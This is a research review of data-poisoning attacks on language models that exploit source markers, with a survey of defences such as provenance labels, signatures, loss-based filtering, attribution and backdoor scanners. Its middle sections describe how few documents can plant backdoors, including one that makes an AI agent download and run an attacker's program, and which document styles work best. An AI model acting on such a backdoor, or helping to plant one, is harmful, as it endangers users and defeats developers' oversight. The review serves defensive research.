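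*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that sorts web text into twenty tiers and sets a repeat rate for each, following a method from Olmo 3. Because the rates differ, the developers wanted a classifier that could rank documents accurately across the whole range. A slightly higher score could move a document into a tier that the model trains on more often, whereas with a simple filter, a higher score makes no difference once a document has passed.

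Developers train some models again on the best documents in a later stage. Olmo 3's main pretraining mix contains 5.9 trillion tokens. Its developers then train the model on another 100 billion tokens, which include some of their highest-quality pretraining data.

For a claim that appears on several similar pages, the expected number of times the model trains on it is

exposures = number of pages × share of pages kept × repeats per page

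Suppose an attacker publishes the same claim on 1,000 pages. If the pages are written in plain prose, 10% pass the filter and the model trains on each once, for a total of 100 exposures. If they are written in an encyclopedic style, 20% pass and the model trains on each four times, for a total of 800. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a marker could increase a claim's exposure eightfold even if the model learned the same amount from each copy.

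There is good evidence that style alone can raise a document's score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents like Wikipedia articles while keeping the information the same. They then scored both versions with three classifiers that developers use to select educational text.

| Average score | FineWeb-Edu | NemoCurator Mixtral | NemoCurator Nemotron |
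|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Wikipedia-style versions | 1.49 | 1.60 | 1.59 |

The classifiers' scores run from about 0 to 5, and a common threshold is 3. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

Part of the problem may come from the language model ratings used to train the classifiers. Three people rated 100 of the documents using the same instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers chose documents whose classifier scores had changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical documents.

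The study did not train a model on the selected text, so it shows only that style can affect selection. The researchers acknowledge that the rewriting produced some errors, and a rewrite could make a badly organised page more useful for learning. But a classifier that gives higher scores to clear prose doesn't measure whether the prose is true.

If the developer scores whole pages for quality, even a badly written planted comment gets the article's score and is repeated in training as often as the article. An attacker could then get more exposures from comments on carefully written articles than from the same comments elsewhere. This is another inference, because Graf and colleagues measured whether pages passed the filters but not how often a model would train on them.

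### Small numbers of documents can plant a backdoor

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* is the main evidence that an attacker may need very few documents. The researchers pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then random tokens.

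Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required the same share of training text for every model, the largest would have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents.

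The researchers also finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch to German slowly weakened as the model continued training on clean text.

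In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour through the whole training process. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The poisoned documents were meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The trigger was a rare string in one version and any file path containing a certain company's name in the other.

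| Model size | Success with the rare string | Success with the file path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 51.9% |
| 4 billion | 10.5% | 92.7% |

These results are for models whose training data contained 0.1% poisoned tokens, measured after all later training. An attack counted as successful on a prompt if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it produces high figures. If each attempt had an 8% chance of success, the attack would count as successful on about 93% of prompts.

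Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 0.0005% of tokens, or 2,500 documents, for the largest model with the rare string. The success rate was 1.4%, or about 14 of roughly 1,000 prompts. The trigger caused these successes, because the agent never ran the command on the same tasks without it. The result shows that the backdoor can survive at this level, but it is weak evidence of how often, because this was a single training run and a higher dose of 0.01% produced a lower rate of 0.8%.

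The attack's success depended heavily on how the documents presented it. The figures above come from documents that described the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a changelog or a forum answer. Documents that imitated conversations with an agent did much worse. With these, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the file path and none with the rare string.

Official-looking technical documents worked very well, but this doesn't show that source markers help. Hu and colleagues mixed many styles and did not compare, say, official manuals with anonymous forum posts. They did compare prose documents with conversations, but those differed in much more than their apparent source, so the comparison can't show whether looking official helped.

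### Changing a preference takes more text

A backdoor changes a model's output only when a trigger is present, but many attackers would rather influence what the model tells everyone. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack by pretraining models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations. These conversations favoured one product over another or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison, such as whether Texas is larger than California.

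After clean instruction and preference training, the models still favoured the planted answers more than unpoisoned models did. The researchers measured this by comparing the probabilities of two answers, so a model could count as affected without stating the false claim in a normal conversation. At least one model, the largest, did state a false claim, that Texas was slightly smaller than California.

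Zhang and colleagues' often-cited finding that 0.001% of the training data is enough for a lasting attack applies only to their gibberish backdoor. They tested false preferences only at 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. If they divided these evenly among the experiment's 100 comparisons, each had about a million tokens.

Graf and colleagues later tested smaller amounts of poison with three pairs of companies. When trained without poison, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the promoted company in 52.5% of test comparisons.

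| Planted share of tokens | Increase after pretraining | Increase after finetuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

The model learned the preference even at the lowest level, but most of the effect disappeared after finetuning. Each pair of companies had only 20 test comparisons, so the two or three points that remained could easily be noise. When the researchers removed the question-and-answer labels to make the planted text look more natural, the effect on this model after finetuning was slightly negative.

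The studies disagree about how model size affects how much of the poisoning a model keeps. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for preferences. The attacks, model sizes and later training all differed, so extrapolating any of these trends to a large commercial model would be risky.

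### Why the backdoor count does not carry over

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Smallest amount with a measured effect | Effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Not tested after chat training |
| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command after a trigger | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 1.4% of prompts |
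| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | About 1 million tokens | Clear |
| Zhang and colleagues | False preferences | 100 million tokens for all comparisons, the only amount tested | Measurable |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | About 520,000 tokens in the largest model | Close to zero |

Even for a simple backdoor, the figure of 250 documents can be misleading. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, while the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' survival test were about 50 tokens long, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text. Graf and colleagues use the 250-document result to estimate how many pages an attacker would have to target, but nobody has shown that 250 short comments would be enough.

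Clean training text also competes with a false belief, but not with a rare trigger. Suppose a training set contains 250 documents that place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and 1,000 that place it in Paris, so the false documents make up 20% of the total. If the developer collects twenty times as much clean text, there may be 20,000 documents that place it in Paris, and the false share falls to 1.2%. If a trigger appears in no other text, the attacker's 250 documents are still the only ones that show the model what comes after it.

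This probably explains much of why the number stays nearly constant for backdoors. The researchers suggest a different but compatible reason, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples. For a well-known fact, the amount of false text an attacker needs could grow with the dataset. Obscure claims may behave more like triggers, since few other documents contradict them.

Building up a marker's reputation requires many claims and other documents that confirm them. The alias experiment used 1,000 people per tag in a small finetuning dataset, so we can't infer from it how many documents a new marker would need in pretraining.

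An attacker who borrows an established marker doesn't need to supply accurate text, because the real source already has. They still need enough false text to change the model's answer, and no experiment has measured whether the marker reduces the amount needed. If it does, the effect would be easiest to detect in a test that uses fewer documents than an attack without the marker needs.

### Connecting entry, selection and learning

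None of these experiments shows that a forged or borrowed source marker made a model adopt more false content in a realistic training run. Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could get data into a collection, and Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed how style affects selection. Hu and colleagues followed planted text from pretraining to a finished agent, but they assumed the text would get into the dataset and did not vary its source.

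Graf and colleagues estimated how many comments would survive processing. In a separate experiment, they mixed chosen amounts of planted text into training data to study what models learned from it. They did not train a model on the pages whose comments survived processing, or compare comments on reputable sites with the same comments on unknown sites.

An experimenter could safely adapt the pretraining test described earlier by putting the invented claims in comments on archived pages and processing those pages normally. They would also have to count how often the model trained on each claim, because pages from reputable sites might simply pass the filters more often or be repeated more often. Graf and colleagues' largest pretraining run took about nine hours on four computing nodes, so a university group should be able to afford a small version of this test.

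## Defences and what they protect against

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) groups defences against data poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Researchers have tested some of each kind, mostly against backdoors planted during finetuning. Nobody appears to have tested them against an attack that relies on a source marker, and measures aimed at the markers themselves are so far only proposals.

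| Defence | Evidence against other kinds of poisoning | Marker attacks it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the pipeline assign source labels | None known | Borrowing a marker |
| Separating comments from the host's text | None known | Borrowing a marker |
| Signed provenance | None known | Borrowing a marker, or discrediting a rival by impersonation |
| Filtering out suspicious text | Mixed | Supplying a finetuning set |
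| Removing or limiting markers in training | None known | Borrowing or building up a marker |
| Training for less time or in smaller steps | Moderate, at a cost in accuracy | Unclear |
| Training-data attribution | Partly successful | Any, once someone notices a false answer |
| Backdoor detection | Good for simple triggers | Few |
| Retraining without the suspect text | Moderate, after filtering | Any, if the developer knows which text to remove |
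| Swapped-marker test | None known | Detects a marker's effect but does not remove it |

### Keeping imitation labels out of the data

When a developer's program writes a web address above each training document, a page could contain its own address line in the same format, and the model might treat the text below that line as a new document from the site it names.

To stop people from forging source labels, the program that adds the labels would take the source only from the crawler's own record, and delete or alter anything on the page that looks like a label. A safer design would give labels a special token that the software never produces when it converts page text into tokens, so nobody could create a label by typing one.

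The same cleaning would help with a finetuning set from an outside supplier. A developer can count how often each string appears at the start of an item and remove any common ones with no obvious purpose. This would remove the tag but leave the claims.

Plain attributions such as "according to the encyclopedia" are harder to defend against, because honest writers use them too. This may matter less than it seems, since *Believe It or Not* found that naming famous institutions in training documents made almost no difference. The recorded address is also the marker that pretraining experiments have studied most.

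*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) takes the idea further by building a signal of where text came from into the model itself. It adds three learned components to existing models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and trains them in two stages. The researchers tested the design against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads while doing a task. They did not test it against poisoning. A signal like this would be hard to forge in training data as well, but it would still be wrong whenever the pipeline recorded the wrong origin.

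### Separating comments from the host's text

A correctly recorded address doesn't help if the page at that address contains an attacker's comment. Graf and colleagues propose several measures against this but tested none of them.

One defence is for the extraction software to recognise comments and either remove them or filter them separately. If the software removed nine in ten of the comments that now survive extraction, an attacker would need about ten times as many attempts to poison the same number of documents. However, removing comments and forum answers would also discard a lot of useful text. A developer could instead keep each comment as a separate document labelled as a comment, which would let the model learn how reliable comments are without attributing them to the host site.

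Graf and colleagues also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. This would miss attackers who create accounts, and it would penalise legitimate articles with open comment forms.

Their third suggestion is for developers to compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag pages where users have added text. The same comparison could probably catch an expired domain whose contents change completely after a sale, or a false edit to an encyclopedia that lasted only a few days. But the check requires at least two copies of a page, and it would flag many harmless pages because busy ones gain honest comments all the time.

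Website owners could require accounts, limit how often people post, and look for repetitive comments. A few companies and projects could make a large difference, because WordPress ran 85.2% of the pages with comments in the study.

These measures address only attackers who borrow a marker by placing text on someone else's page. They don't apply to an attacker who builds up a new source and publishes on their own site, because there is no host text to separate from the attacker's.

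### Why a signature proves origin and not truth

Digital signatures are stronger evidence of who published something. A publisher's software computes a short fingerprint of a file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

C2PA (2025), an industry coalition, maintains a standard for attaching provenance records to images, recordings and documents. These records, called Content Credentials, can contain statements about when and where someone made a file, what they changed and whether they used AI. *AI Data Security*, published in May 2025 by US security agencies and international partners, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking to developers as general good practice, but does not address source markers.

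If a newspaper signs an article that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the signature will be valid, because the newspaper did publish those words. C2PA states that its credentials don't establish whether the provenance data is "true", only whether it is well formed and free of tampering. This limit also applies to statements about the file's history. A photographer could sign a false statement about where a picture was taken, and the signature would still pass the check.

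A signature would make it harder to impersonate a publisher, whether to borrow its reputation or to damage it with invented errors. It could also expose the sale of an expired domain, because the buyer gets the address but not the previous owner's secret key. Signatures would not stop an attacker who builds up trust in their own marker, because they can sign a hundred accurate articles and then a false one with the same valid key.

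A provenance record can also be incomplete. C2PA notes that someone may modify a file without updating the record, and that a later signer can attach a new credential, after which trust depends on that signer. If a newspaper's software signed whole pages automatically, its signature would also cover readers' comments.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memory in AI agents, uses trust scores that depend on attackers being unable to raise the trust level of what they write. It cites Louck's argument that this can't be taken for granted, because an agent may summarise untrusted text and store the summary as its own, or accept corroboration that the attacker manufactured. Training pipelines have a similar weakness. If a developer's language model rewrites a web page that contains a false claim, and the pipeline labels the result with the name of the developer's own dataset, the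 claim appears to come from a more trustworthy source than the original page.

### Filtering suspicious text

Filters have been tested experimentally for longer than any other defence here. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) planted training examples that made a model treat any review mentioning a chosen phrase as positive. They ranked the training data by how improbable each text was according to a language model, and separately by how similar it was to the reviews the poisoned model got wrong. With either ranking, someone could easily find about half of the poison, but would have to inspect a large part of the training set to find 90%.

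*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) extended this kind of attack to models trained on many tasks at once. With 100 mislabelled poisoned examples among roughly 5,000, a three-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase as positive, averaged over 13 tasks absent from its training. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, which a human checker would have passed, the rate was 55.6%.

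To filter out the poison, Wan and colleagues finetuned a model on the data for two passes and computed its loss on each example. Examples with wrong labels tended to have a high loss, so they removed the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss, which included half of the poison. They also tried stopping training early and lowering the learning rate.

| Defence | Negative texts labelled positive | Loss of accuracy |
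|---|---|---|
| None, ten passes through the data | 92.8% | none |
| Remove the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss, then retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
| Ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate | 29.9% | 8.0% |

These reductions are useful, but none comes close to eliminating the problem, and each makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. Wan and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't know about an attack would have to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution.

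How well the filter worked also depended heavily on when the loss was measured. After six passes the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data. With a model that had not been finetuned, the figure was 22.4%.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tried the same filter on Llama-7B, against poison that taught the model to refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The paper suggests that the poison had low loss because refusals were easier to learn than full answers. However, it used a model trained for six passes, and the filter had also done badly after six passes in the original tests, so we can't tell whether measuring the loss earlier in training would have worked.

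More recent filters have done little better against poison that looks like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding every poisoned example and flagging no clean ones. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues found one kind of poison that none of 11 data-level defences reliably removed. Those defences included paraphrasing and a judge with a full description of the attack. Audits of the finished model sometimes detected the poison. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against correctly labelled or stealthy poison.

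Simple filters can still stop attackers who don't disguise their text. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted undisguised text, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every piece of it low quality.

Source markers would make poisoned data harder for these filters to catch in some ways. The accurate articles that build up a marker's reputation contain nothing for a filter to find. Loss doesn't help much either, because the alias experiment produced the same training loss under both tags, and surprising but true news can have a high loss. Deduplication is worth doing for other reasons, but it removes only repeated copies and had no effect on planted comments.

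A filter that scores reliability could at least avoid favouring text that falsely carries a trusted source's name. *TRACE* (2025) trained a small model to score the reliability of web text, with no source appearing in both the training and the test data, so the model couldn't do well by memorising which outlets were good. But a model that scores only the text may still favour a reliable-sounding style, as the classifiers did when a language model rewrote pages to resemble Wikipedia.

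### Removing or limiting markers during training

The simplest change to training is to leave out the addresses, as most developers already do. A model can't learn to favour an address it never receives. However, the developer gives up the faster learning that Gao and colleagues reported. The text itself can also still contain claims about its source.

A compromise would be to replace addresses with random strings, which would defeat lookalike domains but not an attacker who builds up a new site.

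Another compromise is to keep only the most common addresses and label every other document "unknown", which could make building up a marker slower. Gao and colleagues did this in one of their experiments to find out which addresses helped the model. When they kept the top 2% of addresses, each one covered more than about 100 documents, and together they covered 65% of the text. When they kept the top 0.2%, each covered more than about 1,000 documents. A new site would have to get that many documents through the filters before the model could tell it apart from any other unknown site. The models did slightly worse than with all the addresses, and an attacker could still buy an old domain that was already on the list.

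Ending training with a cooldown without markers did not stop Gao and colleagues' model from responding to addresses in the prompt. They also tried leaving addresses off a random tenth of the documents throughout training, and that model scored almost as well on benchmarks, at 56.4% compared with 56.7%. Neither experiment measured whether the model had learned one site's claims better than another's. If it had, removing the addresses at the end would be too late, because the claims would already be in the weights.

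Changing the batch size is a more speculative defence than early stopping or a lower learning rate, since its effect in the alias experiment was unclear. Wan and colleagues showed that the other two made a real poisoning attack less effective. They argued that poisoned examples are outliers and take longer to learn. This may not hold for a false claim in ordinary prose about a subject that few other documents mention.

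Further training on clean data can weaken what an attacker planted, as it did with the company preferences that Graf and colleagues tested. It is less dependable against backdoors. Hu and colleagues found that some backdoors survived the whole training process in their experiments.

### Why labelling text as false is a weak safeguard

*Negation Neglect* is strong evidence against keeping known false documents in the training data and adding a warning to them. Finetuned models treated the claims as true almost as often with warnings as without them.

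Warnings usually work better in a prompt, but even there models can ignore very plain statements about reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options, along with a predictor's choice and how often the predictor was right. A predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so a model should ignore it. If the predictor is never right, the model can rule out its choice. But in both cases, both models moved substantially towards the predicted option. They also moved further towards it when the stated reliability was 1% than when it was 5%, so they were clearly not using the number as a probability.

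Deleting false text from training data, or rewriting it so that the sentences themselves deny the claim, is usually better than adding a warning. Deletion is simple once the developer has identified the document, which they would also have to do before adding a warning. Rewriting makes more sense when the model should be able to correct people who repeat a rumour.

Like a warning, a marker that means "unreliable" does not necessarily stop a model from learning the content it marks. In the alias experiment, the model still internalised some definitions under the unreliable tag. Even a defence that worked as intended might therefore only reduce how much the model learned from bad sources.

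### Tracing a false answer to its training data

If a model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, a developer will want to know which documents taught it that. Training-data attribution takes an answer and the training set, and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed. Many methods use influence functions, which *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes as estimating how a model's output would change if the developer added or removed one example, without retraining the model. For a small increase in the weight given to one example,

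change in output ≈ −(output gradient) · H⁻¹(gradient of the example's loss)

Here H is the matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move. Apart from H⁻¹, the formula is much like the dot product that determines how much a training step on a definition helps with a question. An example has a large influence on an answer if learning the example also makes the answer more likely.

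*f-INE* (2025) tested attribution on a small instruction dataset containing poison that made a model more negative about Joe Biden. Its method ranked more than 60% of the poisoned instructions in the most influential 20% of the data, compared with 44% for an earlier method called LESS and 20% for a random ranking. A reviewer could find most of the poison by reading a fifth of the dataset, which is practical for a thousand examples but not for a web crawl.

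*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) defends models that summarise documents. It selects the most influential 20% of training examples, then looks among them for summaries that don't match their documents, such as a negative summary of a positive review. It removes the effect of these mismatched examples by training the model on them in the opposite direction. The method assumes that poisoned examples have unusually large influence, which may be true of a few odd examples but less true of a claim spread over thousands of ordinary-looking pages.

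Influence estimates can also be wrong. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that several recent studies found that the estimated influence of training data on a language model corresponds only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting that data.

An attack with a marker would add two difficulties. First, someone has to notice the false answer before anyone can trace it. Second, if the attacker built up the marker with accurate text, attribution may identify the false article but miss the hundreds of accurate ones that made the model learn so readily from the false one. Influence functions estimate the effect of one example at a time around the final weights, so they could easily miss text that mattered only because it changed how the model learned later text. Removing only the false article would leave the model prone to learn from the next false article with the same marker.

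### Why backdoor detectors are a poor fit

Backdoor detectors look for a string or situation that switches on unusual behaviour. Microsoft's scanner *Trigger in the Haystack* tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it memorised, then searches them for recurring strings that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. In one of the harder tests, where the backdoor made models write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. Its developers tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it works mainly on triggers that are fixed strings.

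*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers by examining a model's weights, without running the model. In two small models, the method's top candidate was a token from the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

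Some detectors are worse at catching triggers that depend on context. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC scores above 0.94 for a fixed trigger, meaning that a triggered input scored higher than a clean one more than 94% of the time. Methods that examine activations did worse when the trigger was a biography describing a software engineer. *BackFlush* (2026) adds that many existing detectors assume narrow kinds of trigger and don't generalise to misinformation.

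An attack with a source marker needs no trigger in the user's question, so a scanner has none to find. A scanner might detect that adding an address to a prompt changes the model's answers, but in a model trained with addresses, thousands of legitimate ones have the same effect.

### Retraining and the swapped-marker test

The most direct way to find out what a suspect source did is to retrain the model without it and compare the answers. Wan and colleagues did this on a small scale when they retrained their model on the filtered data. Repeating finetuning is often manageable, but removing a source from the pretraining data can mean starting again from scratch. To counter a marker that an attacker has built up, the developer would have to leave out everything from that source, including the accurate text.

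Retraining requires the developer to already suspect something in the data, though. A developer who only wants to know whether a marker affects learning could measure the internalisation gap with a proposed swapped-marker test, but nobody appears to have published a protocol for it.

The developer would write 400 harmless claims about invented people and places, so that no other text confirms or contradicts them, and randomly split them into two groups of 200. In one training run, the documents about the first group carry the marker being tested, and those about the second carry a neutral one. In another run, the developer swaps the markers and changes nothing else. Both models then answer questions about the claims, with no marker in the prompt.

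Suppose that in the first run the model adopts 60% of the claims with the marker and 45% of those with the neutral one. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.45 × 0.55/200) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. The gap is therefore 15 points with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 10, so it could plausibly be as small as 5 points or as large as 25.

The swap shows how much of that gap came from the claims themselves. Suppose the second run produces these results:

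| Claims | With the marker | With the neutral marker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Second group | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

The marker accounted for 10 points of the original 15-point gap. The other 5 came from an uneven division of the claims, which made the first group easier to learn whichever marker it carried. Chance differences between training runs could also affect the gap, so a careful developer would repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds.

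The test can't show whether anyone intended the effect, since a reliable encyclopedia might produce a gap for good reasons. It also covers only the markers the developer thinks to include. Someone who tests 20 markers should expect about one to show a gap by chance at this level of confidence. Measuring a gap to within 5 points takes about 800 claims per marker. Running the test by finetuning a finished model takes much less compute than two pretraining runs, but the result would then apply to finetuning rather than pretraining.

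The closest published tests keep a claim fixed and change its source in the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) does this with fictional informants who have identical track records. It also describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and colleagues that attributes altered answers to real news sites and checks whether a model misjudges a site's reliability or judges it correctly but fails to use that judgment. A test in training would need to control the claims just as carefully, but would measure what effect remained when the source was no longer shown.

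### Teaching a model which sources to rely on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a developer could use the same effect an attacker would exploit to make a model learn less from misinformation. The special token in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment gives some reason to think this could work.

A developer could label each source for reliability and include enough well-confirmed text for the model to learn what the labels mean. If this worked, a false claim that appeared on many poor websites would have less effect on the model, even if no filter had caught it. *The SMeL Test* offers one standard for the finished model, which should leave out untrustworthy sources' claims when it summarises mixed documents. That standard covers only sources in the prompt, so the developer would also need the swapped-marker test.

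An attacker could also learn from a positive result on that test how much a forged label would help. Suppose that a trusted label increases the adoption of obscure claims by 15 points and covers 990 true claims and 10 forged ones. The model would adopt about 149 more true claims and one or two more false ones. Most people would accept that trade-off, but it doesn't deter an attacker who cares about a single claim. The label also makes forgery more attractive, because without it an attacker would gain nothing by imitating a trusted source.

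Someone also has to decide which sources are reliable. Liao and Cao acknowledge that the professional ratings they used for comparison are contested and centred on the English-speaking world. They warn that attackers could exploit a model's response to source identity to launder or suppress content. In training, a rating that is too low could suppress content even without an attacker, because the model would learn less from the outlet's accurate reports. Even a fair rating can be too crude, because a newspaper that is excellent on local politics may be poor on medicine.

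The risk may be greater in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could more easily saturate such a language with poisoned text. Reliability labels could help, but these languages would probably have fewer rated sources for a model to learn from, and each one would be a more valuable target.

A developer who wanted the benefits would therefore need most of the data-side defences as well. The pipeline would have to assign the label itself and attach it only to text the source had written, not to the comments below it. The developer would also need to be able to withdraw a label, and to retrain the model if the source had already misused it.
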